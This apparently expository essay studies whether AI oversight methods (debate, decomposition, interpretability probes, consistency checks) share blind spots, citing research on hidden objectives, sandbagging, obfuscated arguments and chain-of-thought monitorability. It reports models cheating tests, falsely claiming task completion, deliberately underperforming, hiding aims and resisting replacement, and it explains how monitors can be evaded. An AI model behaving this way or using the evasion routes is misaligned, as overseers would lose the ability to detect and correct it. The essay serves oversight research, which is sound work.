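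The value of agreement between two methods depends on whether they fail independently. In Littlewood and Wright's example, where verification and testing could share a fault, the engineer ended up less confident after using both than after testing alone.

The usual example of robustness at its best is the French physicist Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance. In *Les Atomes* (1913) he compared about a dozen determinations. One came from how tiny grains of resin thin out with height in a liquid, and another from how far such grains wander in a given time. Others came from the blue of the sky, which depends on how air scatters sunlight, from the radiation of hot bodies, and from radioactive decay. The values were close to one another, and many scientists who had doubted that molecules existed came to accept that they did.

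Perrin needed the size of his resin grains to calculate Avogadro's number, so a sceptic could have blamed the result on an error in measuring them. The estimate from sunlight scattered in the sky supports his result because it does not depend on the grains, so an error in their size could not have made the two values agree. Repeating the experiment with the same grains and microscope would not have ruled out that error.

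Perrin had another advantage that overseers of AI lack. His methods returned a number, and methods that were wrong for unrelated reasons could have returned values thousands of times apart. An oversight method returns only a pass or a flag, so two faulty methods can easily agree by chance. Overseers could recover some of this advantage by asking for more specific verdicts. If a debate and a decomposition both identify the same one of fifty experiments as faulty, the agreement is unlikely to be chance. This works only for flags, because methods that find nothing wrong have no specific findings to compare.

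### Ruling out rivals

Schupbach argues that no definition in terms of probabilistic independence captures what makes evidence like Perrin's diverse. His example is Brownian motion, the constant, irregular movement of small particles in a fluid, which Perrin also took as evidence for molecules. The botanist Robert Brown first saw it in pollen grains and thought something about those grains caused it. He then saw it in other pollens, other organic matter and finally inorganic particles. Over the next 75 years, other experimenters varied the fluid, the container and the surroundings.

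By the simplest definition, two methods are independent if the result of one doesn't change the probability of the other's result. Brown's experiments don't meet this definition. Observing movement in water makes movement in ethanol more likely, because the two experiments are almost identical except for the liquid.

Wimsatt's definition requires only that the experiments be misleading independently of each other, but this condition fails too. Experiments with pollen in water and stone dust in water could both mislead because of the water, the lighting or the way the experimenter suspended the particles, so learning that one was misleading would make anyone doubt the other.

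The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd proposed that two results are independent if each supports the hypothesis equally strongly whether or not the other is known. Conditional independence guarantees this. Results from different pollens don't meet the definition, because once several pollens have moved, one more adds little support. The results are also not independent if the hypothesis about molecules is false. A vital force in pollen might then cause the movement, and seeing one pollen move would make it much more likely that the next will.

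Schupbach adds that requiring only partial independence does not help, because some of these experiments are far from independent and still worked well. He prefers an account based on the philosopher Paul Horwich's idea that evidence is diverse if it tends to eliminate the most plausible competing hypotheses. A good second experiment can be almost identical to the first if it differs in the one respect that a rival explanation depends on.

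Made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose that a botanist in Brown's day gives probability 0.2 to unseen agitation in the liquid, 0.4 to something peculiar to Brown's first pollen, and 0.4 to a force in all living matter. All three explanations predict that the first pollen will move, so watching more of it changes nothing. Then other pollens move as well. If that had only a 5% chance under the explanation about the first pollen, the probability of agitation in the liquid rises to

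0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4) = 0.32.

When inorganic dust moves too, which is just as unlikely if living matter is the cause, the probability rises to at least 0.2/(0.2 + 0.02 + 0.02), or about 0.83.

Under this objection, the value of two passes still depends on how often flawed work passes both methods. But work can be flawed in many different ways, and an overseer who chooses methods that catch different faults can make flawed work pass both less often than it would if the methods were conditionally independent.

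Suppose half of all flawed assessments are based on misread experiments, and the other half describe a successor that concealed its aims during testing. A debate passes 5% of the first group and 35% of the second, so it passes 20% of flawed work overall. Assume that the verdicts of any two methods are independent within each group, and that each method passes 90% of sound work.

| Second method | Flawed work that passes both | Confidence after two passes, from even odds |
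|---|---|---|
| Weak on concealment, like the debate | 6.25% | 0.928 |
| Conditionally independent of the debate | 4% | 0.953 |
| Weak on misread experiments instead | 1.75% | 0.979 |

Each possible partner passes 20% of flawed work, so scoring them one at a time would not tell the overseer which to choose.

The same approach suggests how to follow up when a probe finds no hidden aim in a successor model. The successor may have none, or it may have one that it represents in a way the probe was not trained to recognise, or one that stayed inactive during the test. The probe may also be broken. To check for a broken probe, researchers can run it on a model organism with a planted aim. This simple check does more to rule out that explanation than a debate would. Running the probe on different inputs might rule out an inactive aim.

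Schupbach concedes that the account is unfinished. Horwich's calculation assumes that the hypothesis guarantees the results, that its rivals exclude one another, and that the list of rivals is complete. In real science the list usually leaves out explanations that nobody has thought of. It may leave out many when a successor is more capable than its examiners, because the successor could hide an aim in ways they haven't thought of.

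### Ten papers with one assumption

A real safety assessment would draw on many pieces of research, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that the uncertainties in that research are bound to be correlated, for three reasons. The agents doing the research share weights, architecture, training data and training pressures. For example, agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. The human reviewers also share biases, and the research process involves shared assumptions, methods and concepts. An assessment can therefore be badly overconfident even if every paper in it reports a correct result and an accurate margin of error.

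In one example, ten papers each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Treated as independent, the papers make scheming look very unlikely. But they might all assume the persona selection model, roughly the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. If they do and nobody allows for it, scheming is much more likely than it seems.

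Bowkis and colleagues give no figures for this, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and the theory that ten papers all rely on has a 90% chance of being right. If the theory is right, each paper has a 90% chance of being reassuring when the agent is not scheming and a 45% chance when it is. If the theory is wrong, every paper is reassuring either way. Now suppose all ten papers are reassuring. Someone who treats them as independent will put the probability of scheming at about 0.3%. Allowing for the shared theory raises it to nearly 20%.

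Dependence is easy to spot when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that it can also exist within a group of results when no two of them are correlated. Suppose that three methods each pass 200 of 1,000 flawed assessments and that every pair passes 40 in common, as conditional independence predicts. If all three methods were independent, 8 flawed assessments would pass all three. But if every pair passes the same 40, then 40 pass all three. An overseer who tested the methods two at a time would miss this dependence. After two passes, confidence would be 0.953, as the simple formula gives, but a third pass would lower it to 0.948 instead of raising it to 0.989. This could happen if any concealment that defeats two of the methods also defeats the third.

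The dependence between methods can also change suddenly. If the next agent learns gradient hacking (influencing its own training to protect its aims), every method whose paper treated this as out of scope fails at the same time.

All these problems affect human research too, and Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for expecting AI research to be worse:

- Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.
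- Agents make mistakes unlike human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.
- Shared weights, data and training make agents' work more alike than the work of different people.
- Agents can produce research in much larger volumes, which creates more connections to keep track of and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.
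- Some arguments may rest on concepts that people cannot follow at all.

The evidence for this comparison is thin so far. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will misreport their work, but people caught these cases, so they don't show that AI errors escape reviewers more often than human errors do. The argument from shared weights is stronger, because papers from ten copies of one agent plainly have more in common than papers from ten laboratories, regardless of how well agents deceive.

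Assessors can test a shared assumption directly instead of looking for independent papers. If ten papers assume the persona selection model, one experiment that would come out differently if the theory were false is worth more than ten further papers that assume it. Agents make such experiments easier to run. They also allow a control that human science lacks. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, and nobody could assemble a group of physicists who had never heard of it. Developers could in principle train an agent on data that leaves a theory out, or run the same agent a thousand times on solved problems and count its mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a body of papers while another team tries to find them.

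This reply works for assumptions that somebody has identified. In the ten-paper example, the correlation is unknown. If the same agents decide which assumptions to test, they may all overlook the same assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the number of results that an assessment has to combine. An agent could periodically write a few new papers meant to capture what a large body of research has found, and a separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those papers alone. More accurate predictions would indicate a better condensed set. Reviewers would have fewer papers to read and fewer correlations to estimate. But a condensed set that reproduces the original conclusions perfectly could also reproduce an assumption they all share. Having an agent pick out the key papers instead has a similar drawback, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, because the assessors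 have to trust its choice.

### What training does to a blind spot

Pressure from training can change how strongly a pass supports the work being sound, even if the methods don't change. In the earlier example, two methods each pass 90% of sound work, share a blind spot covering 10% of flawed work, and each pass one in nine of the ordinary flaws. Starting from even odds, two passes gave a confidence of 0.88 that the work was sound.

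Now suppose that developers reward the author of the assessments whenever its work passes. Training removes flaws that the methods catch, until half of the remaining flawed work lies in the blind spot. A flawed assessment now passes both methods with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × (1/9)², or 0.506. If sound and flawed work are still equally common, then

P(sound | two passes) = 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.506) = 0.62.

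One pass also gives 0.62, so the second method has stopped adding anything.

The assumption of even odds matters here, because training might also make more of the work sound. When training removes a flaw, the author may have learned to do the work properly, or to make errors of a kind that the methods miss. The table shows what happens to 1,000 assessments in each case.

| | Sound | Ordinary flaws | Blind-spot flaws | Pass both methods | Confidence after two passes |
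|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 450 | 50 | 461 | 0.88 |
| 200 ordinary flaws turn into blind-spot flaws | 500 | 250 | 250 | 658 | 0.62 |
| 248 ordinary flaws turn into sound work | 748 | 202 | 50 | 658 | 0.92 |

In both cases the pass rate rises from 46% to 66%, so the developers would see the same improvement whether the author had become more careful or better at getting past the checks. Real training would presumably do some of each.

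### Holding a method out

A held-out method is a check whose results nobody has used to train or select the work. Suppose that a third method passes 90% of sound work and 20% of flawed work of every kind, including the kind that the first two miss. Applied to the 658 assessments that passed both, it flags 37% of them if training moved flaws into the blind spot, but only 16% if training made the work sound. The developers can therefore tell from the flag rate which of the two happened. Confidence in the assessments that the third method passes also rises, to 0.88 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. All of this requires that the held-out method not share the blind spot, so the developers still need one that rests on different assumptions.

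In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that apply this principle to the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that a grader scores highly. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitors that read it. If a grader punished every mention of a plan to cheat, a model could raise its score either by not cheating or by no longer mentioning it. A grader that sees only the answer puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, which a monitor can still read. Publishing the guideline does not show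 how closely training runs follow it.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct training pressure on it. Training on answers alone may still change how the model reasons in writing, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.

In March 2026 the evidence looked encouraging. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a study in which researchers told models to control their chains of thought, for example by reasoning about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Success rates across more than 13 frontier models ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were below 10%. When the instruction applied to the final answers instead, the same models succeeded 38% to 69% of the time. More reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers reduced the models' ability to control their reasoning by more than a factor of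 ten.

That November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase this control. It also reported that models can do more reasoning without writing it down if they predict text better before any such training or have certain architectural changes. OpenAI considers both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This is compatible with the March finding, since the March study measured one kind of reinforcement learning and OpenAI claims only that such training can have the opposite effect. Still, developers can't assume that a chain of thought will stay informative just because no grader reads it.

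One response is to train for readable reasoning without using a monitor's verdicts. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its chain of thought has high mutual information with its output, meaning that knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. This improved monitorability in all three model organisms they tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case through training against a monitor. Because the reward involves no monitor, the model has no direct incentive to fool one. But the reward depends on how well the reasoning predicts the output, so it is unclear whether it would help expose an aim that has not yet affected any output.

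Developers can also make a held-out method much less informative without training on it, by retraining until a model passes. Suppose a flawed successor passes a held-out probe 20% of the time, and the developers retrain whenever the probe fires. Each attempt leaves the hidden aim in place but gives a fresh 20% chance that the probe will miss it. The probability that a flawed successor passes at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49, within three attempts and 0.89 within ten. A sound successor is almost certain to have passed within ten attempts, so the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 4.5 on a single attempt to about 1.1. An overseer who sees only the final pass cannot tell how many attempts came before it, and would need a record of every version that the probe flagged.

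## What debate, decomposition, interpretability and consistency checks have in common

A check can miss a flaw in two ways. The flaw may never show up in anything the check looks at, or it may show up and whoever is looking may fail to recognise it. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, put this into a formula for a system that checks mathematical reasoning step by step:

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it | exposed).

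If a check exposes 90% of flaws and its judge recognises 80% of those, it misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%.

The formula fits all four oversight methods because each has to expose a flaw and then recognise it. In a debate, the opponent exposes the flaw and the judge recognises it. In a decomposition, the sub-questions expose it, and the people or models who answer and combine them have to recognise it. Interpretability researchers expose it by turning activations into scores or features, which they interpret using a threshold or a label. A consistency check exposes it as a contradiction, which a simple rule recognises almost perfectly, so nearly all the misses come from flaws that cause no contradiction. Two methods can share a blind spot because they look at the same evidence or because they rely on the same judgement of it.

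### Debate and its judges

Even when the opponent in a debate finds and explains the flaw, the judge reaches the right verdict only by weighing the content of the explanation rather than how well it is worded.

People fall well short of that standard. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes experiments in which 507 people judged claims about ten little-known subjects, such as mirror life and early supersonic airliners. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start from a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true and the false statement, each taking three turns of about 100 words. Hearing the debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one answer did not help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate clearly worked better, but people who heard both sides still chose wrongly 42.4% of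 the time, with only two options to choose from.

Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar models discussed their verdicts, minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did.

Style also sways judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models argue over who committed the crime in four detective stories with known culprits. They then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, add jargon, rely on facts presented early, or include logical fallacies. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was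 accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. None of the four tricks had a significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one model judge, so these tricks would probably have a smaller effect on average. But training a debater to win also selects for whatever sways judges.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as the only judge, using the correct answers just to measure progress. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, and it stayed high much longer. But in early runs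 without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every round, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge-hacking unless developers restrict the players.

Debate may also need a critic that knows more than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, compared with hearing only the solver defend its answer, and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings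 are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, overseers of the successor's assessment would want to know whether the opponent recognises unsound assessments better than the judge, and they cannot measure that without known answers.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human judge as making both random and systematic errors, and practice may not remove the systematic ones. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes an early experiment in which university debaters spent several hours a week for several months arguing over questions about long stories. Judges were about 84% accurate, but they were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions. Even encouraging results may overstate how well people judge. In *Confirmation Bias*, presented in January 2026, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple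 oversight methods seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the example of counting primes, the opponent could always point to the half of the range where the count was false, but some false arguments don't allow this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) discusses a debater who claims that a large number x is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters know that x is not prime from the Miller–Rabin test, which is quick to run. The dishonest one divides the numbers between 1 and x into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one range does, but finding which would mean factoring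 x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

The opponent therefore has to guess which range contains a factor. If one range in ten does, the guess is right one time in ten. The liar then divides the chosen range again, and after three rounds the opponent has one chance in a thousand of having chosen a range with a factor every time. The debate almost always ends on a range that has no factor, and the judge sides with the liar. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. It came up unplanned in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. It could also affect the assessment of the successor. The assessment's author might base the conclusion on 300 test results, and an opponent with good reason to doubt the conclusion might be unable to say which result is misleading.

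Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the opponent's task. A prover divides the claim into sub-claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, assigns probabilities to them without having to name the false one. The prover then chooses a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. The prover earns a reward only if it named the direction correctly, and the reward is proportional to the estimator's error.

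In the example, the estimator would say that one range contains a factor and give each range a 10% probability. The prover can object that 10% is too high for the range it has chosen. It probably is too high, but only by 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way one level down, the error shrinks to 0.01, so hiding flaws earns the prover almost nothing.

The drawback is that honest provers must make stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. A claim that depends on ten sub-claims all being true has a ρ of 10, since their separate chances of failing can add up. The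 theorem guarantees an honest prover a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of division. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the claim with ten parts. An advantage that small could easily disappear in the noise of training.

The protocol rejects correct arguments that are unstable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend as erring on the side of safety. The estimator's computing effort also grows with 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, a factor of 64 for two and about a billion for ten, so the prover can make only a few sub-claims at a time. These results are theoretical, and the July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by defining stability with the wrong kind of probability. The protocol also assumes that the person judging the last sub-claim is right.

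### Decomposition and the final step

A decomposition gives the right verdict if the sub-questions together cover the original question, the answers to them are right, and the rule that combines the answers is right. Splitting a question up makes the answers easier to check, so overseers concentrate on the answers. Recent experiments found many of the problems in the choice of sub-questions and in the combining rule.

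The sub-questions can omit the question they are meant to help answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model broke tasks into parts for people to answer. One task was to decide whether an AI assistant was being deceptive in a conversation. In all three cases the researchers examined, the sub-questions asked what the conversation was about, and none asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered them all correctly without considering deception. For some logic puzzles, the model translated each statement into formal logic with full confidence but did not include solving the puzzle as a step.

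Other errors arise when the answers are combined. In the pilot study *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), researchers divided the job of working out value-added tax among AI agents in finer and coarser ways and traced each wrong result to the first step that failed. With the coarsest divisions, 30 of 49 wrong runs in one setup and 23 of 56 in another first failed in deciding which jurisdiction's rules applied. The finest division removed most of those errors, but 39 of its 46 wrong runs first failed at the last step, where one agent had to reconcile all the earlier records. Two intermediate divisions did best, with 34 wrong runs each.

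*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) gives an everyday example of this. An agent reviewing a company's software subscriptions notices that automated accounts do most of the work in one tool, but it passes on only the human logins, so the tool looks unused when another step compares the figures. Similarly, whoever checks one of the successor's honesty tests might notice that the successor had recognised it as a test, and still report only that the successor passed.

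Even complete and correct answers still have to be combined. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this is easy in most oversight protocols, because the protocol turns a claim into a deductive argument whose conclusion follows from its parts. In a safety assessment, though, each answer is a probability, and the probabilities are correlated. Suppose the conclusion needs ten sub-answers to be right, and each has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is about 60% if their errors are independent, 95% if they all fail in the same cases, and 50% if no two ever fail together. The combining rule has to produce a figure in that range, and checking the sub-answers one by one doesn't show which figure is correct. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator gives a joint distribution over the sub-claims at each step, so it can express correlations among a few claims at a time.

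Splitting does help with flaws that lie inside a single step. Saldivar and Slivinski's system rewrites a solution as a series of states and requires a stated justification for every change between states. They planted errors in 95 proofs. Judges who checked one change at a time caught 94.7% of the errors, and judges who read each proof as a whole caught 83.2%. Checking step by step helped most with unstated assumptions (90.6% against 62.5%) and gave no advantage on arithmetic errors.

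They also describe errors that no check of this kind can catch. If the solver reads "at most" as "at least" in the original problem, every later step can be valid and the answer still wrong. The same can happen when a word's meaning shifts slightly at each step. A decomposition of the assessment could fail this way if "hidden aims" meant any secret goal in the question but, by the end, only goals that showed up in testing. A debate based on the same wording would probably miss the shift too.

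### Interpretability and its labels

To train a probe, researchers record a model's activations on examples they have labelled, such as honest and deceptive statements, and look for a weighted sum of the activations that is high for one group and low for the other. The probe's result for the successor can be right only if the labels mark what the researchers care about and the successor represents its aim in a similar way when they apply the probe.

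The labels are a weak point because nobody has a collection of models known to be scheming. Researchers usually get deceptive examples by instructing a model to lie or putting it in a situation that tempts it to. They then know which statements are false, but a probe trained on these examples might detect that a model is playing a part, which a successor with a real hidden aim would not be doing.

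*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best results. The researchers trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on more realistic cases, in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. With the threshold set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. At the 95% rate, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.05, or about 20, far better than the 4.5 in the earlier examples. But the researchers had to produce the deception themselves to label it, and they did not consider the probes reliable enough to serve as a robust defence.

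Other tools find features first and label them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person, or often another language model, then names each feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. A feature named "concealment" might actually respond to stories about secrets. If the same model names the features and judges the debate, the two methods can make the same mistake about what concealment looks like.

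The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In one case with about 131,000 features, different runs shared only 30% of them. A researcher who finds a feature for some hidden aim can test it by changing its activation and watching what the model does. Finding no such feature is much weaker evidence, since another run might have produced one. If the assessment passes because the search found nothing, it relies on this weaker evidence.

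### Consistency and coherent falsehoods

A consistency check catches a flaw only if the flaw makes two answers conflict. A conflict gives a lower limit on the error, but passing the check doesn't give an upper limit. Suppose the assessment's author puts the chance that the successor deceives its users when writing code at 5%, and the chance that it deceives them at all at 3%. Whatever the right figures are, the errors in those two answers must add up to at least two percentage points. If the author had said 1% and 2%, the check would find nothing, even if the right figures were 60% and 80%.

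*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* includes, for each of its ten subjects, a false general belief and false specific statements that fit it. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed could also believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, and that the accident in 2000 happened on a test flight. These beliefs are all false but consistent with one another. Similarly, the chess programs that Fluri and colleagues tested in 2023 could pass a consistency check while being wrong, if they misjudged a position and its mirror image by the same amount.

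Consistency still gives some evidence of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) scored forecasters by how much a trader could earn by betting against their contradictions. For example, a forecaster that gives both parties a 60% chance of winning the same election offers a guaranteed profit. These scores correlated with the forecasters' accuracy once the outcomes were known. That makes consistency useful for comparing forecasters that developers have not trained to be consistent. It would be weaker evidence after such training, because a model can remove a contradiction by changing its correct answer to match its wrong one.

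### Whether a claim is true, and whether the model believes it

Debate and decomposition test whether the assessment's conclusion is true, while a lie-detecting probe tests whether a model believes what it is saying. Consistency checks look for errors of any kind, but they may also help detect lying, because people tend to contradict themselves more when they are making a story up, and models may too.

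In the example, the successor may say that it has no hidden aims, and the author may write that the evidence supports this. Either model could be lying or mistaken. Suppose first that both are sincere, but that training has given the successor a disposition to resist being replaced, which would appear only if it managed its own servers. No test has put it in that position, and it has no plan that a researcher could find in its activations. The successor is then mistaken when it denies having hidden aims, and so is the author when it agrees.

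This mistake can pass all four checks. The opponent in the debate is a copy of the author, so it has no knowledge of such a disposition either. It can object that the tests didn't cover every situation, but that objection applies to any assessment. The sub-questions are about whether each experiment ran as described, and each did. The probe detects no lie because the author isn't lying, and the author's answers are consistent because they all follow from one mistaken belief.

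Now suppose that the author has seen a run in which the successor switched off its own logging, and has left it out of the assessment. A probe on the author may fire. An opponent with access to the records could find the missing run and would be rewarded for doing so. Sub-questions about how many runs there were and how many the assessment reports would give different numbers. Repeated questioning may lead the author to contradict itself. None of this is certain, because an opponent that shares the author's motives might keep quiet and a careful liar might alter the records. But a lie, unlike an honest mistake, leaves a difference between what a model says and what it represents or has recorded.

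Debate may also favour sincerity because models persuade judges better when they argue for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports this effect, although it also finds that arguing the opposite can lead models to write more elaborate and higher-quality arguments. Sincere debaters' advantage helps when one debater is lying, but it favours the wrong answer when both hold the same false belief, because the debater assigned the right answer is arguing for something it does not believe.

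The value of lie detection therefore depends on how many flawed assessments are lies. Suppose 80% of them are honest mistakes, and a probe catches 95% of lies and raises a false alarm on 1% of sincere statements. It passes 99% of the mistakes and 5% of the lies, which is 80% of all flawed assessments. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then only 1.2, compared with about 20 if every flawed assessment were a lie. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about honest mistakes. They set deliberate sabotage aside and argue that agents not trying to deceive could still produce a badly wrong assessment. If they are right that honest mistakes are the main danger, a clean result from a lie detector should provide very little reassurance.

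### What each pair of methods shares

Suppose the developers do what is easiest. Copies of the author debate each other and answer the sub-questions, and one weaker model judges both the debate and the answers. The author also answers the consistency questions. Researchers probe the successor, which the company trained on much the same data as the author.

| Pair | What the two share | What they do not share |
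|---|---|---|
| Debate and decomposition | The judge, the model, its training data and the wording of the conclusion | How they search: an opponent decides where to look, or a list of sub-questions does |
| Debate and interpretability | Much of the training data, and the judge if the same model labels the features | The model under examination, the wording, and the evidence (text or activations) |
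| Debate and consistency checks | The author's model, its training data and some of the wording | The judge, because a fixed rule decides consistency |
| Decomposition and interpretability | Much of the training data, and the probe's own result if a sub-question asks about it | The model under examination and the wording, unless a sub-question relies on the probe |
| Decomposition and consistency checks | The author's model, its training data and often the wording, since both ask a series of related questions | The judge |
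| Interpretability and consistency checks | Much of the training data, and the model too if people question the successor instead of the author | The judge and the wording |

Of the four methods, debate and decomposition have the most in common. Using the same model as judge in both makes their agreement much weaker evidence, and replacing that model with a panel may help little. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three models judged answers correctly 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge, because the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes. By the study's formula, if the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8, a jury of three has only about 13% less error variance than a single judge.

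Debate and interpretability are the better pair, because writing a persuasive argument doesn't in itself change a probe's reading. Interpretability and consistency checks look closest to independent in the table, but a model can easily give false answers that are consistent with each other. Passing a consistency check is therefore weak evidence, and the check's independence adds little.

That holds only if the overseers keep the probe and the debate independent. Researchers should fix the probe's threshold before the debate and keep its result from the debaters and the judge, so that the debate doesn't just repeat the probe's verdict. People, or a model other than the judge, should label the probe's examples. Neither method should have been used to train the successor. The probe should also run on activations from ordinary use, in case the successor recognises the test sessions that the debate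 discusses. Even then, both methods would miss a disposition that appears only on the successor's own servers.

### Experiments that ran several methods on the same case

Developers can plant a flaw in a model and see which methods find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the reward models used in training, including by exploiting their errors. Four teams that didn't know this tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to bring out odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

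The result suggests that access matters a lot, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how independent the methods are. There was only one model, and the teams used one method to follow up clues from another, so no verdict came from a single method.

Anthropic later gave AI agents the same problem in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single agent found the hidden objective in about one in eight runs. When another agent pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to about four in ten. The runs all came from one model, so the gain probably came from searching in more places. That improves exposure but does not correct an error of judgement that every run makes.

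In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests. Another team tried to identify those models by studying their answers, their internals and their response to further training, but could not do so reliably. The deceptive models imitated weaker ones well enough to defeat checks on their answers. Training a model on a single correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been hiding any, causing false alarms.

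Researchers have also compared oversight methods on ordinary questions with known answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran debate and several simpler protocols on the same 100 mathematics problems, with one model as judge. Debate gave honest answers the biggest advantage. The researchers report an average score for each protocol, which doesn't show whether the protocols failed on the same problems.

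Saldivar and Slivinski's comparison on 185 expert-level problems comes closest to measuring joint errors. Their step-by-step system passed 105 answers, of which 91.4% were right and about nine were wrong. Judges who read solutions as a whole were about as accurate at the same pass rate, but they tended to be wrong on different problems. The errors that two methods shared made up between 14% and 36% of all the errors that either made.

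If each method made nine errors, they shared between two and five of them. If 40 to 80 of the 185 answers were wrong, conditionally independent methods would share only one or two errors. The methods therefore differ usefully, but they may still fail together more often than independence predicts. The counts are very small, and both kinds of judge were language models reading the same solution, so the result is weak evidence about a pair such as debate and a probe.

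None of these studies measures how often two of debate, decomposition, interpretability and consistency checks pass the same flawed work. Measuring this would require many models with planted aims, and a separate verdict from each method on every model. In the earlier example, 4% of flawed assessments got past both methods when the methods were independent, and 11% did when they shared a blind spot. At those rates, researchers testing 100 flawed models would expect about 4 joint misses from independent methods and 11 from methods with a shared blind spot, which is just enough to tell the two cases apart. With five flawed models, they would expect fewer than one joint miss in either case.

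## Mistakes that different language models share

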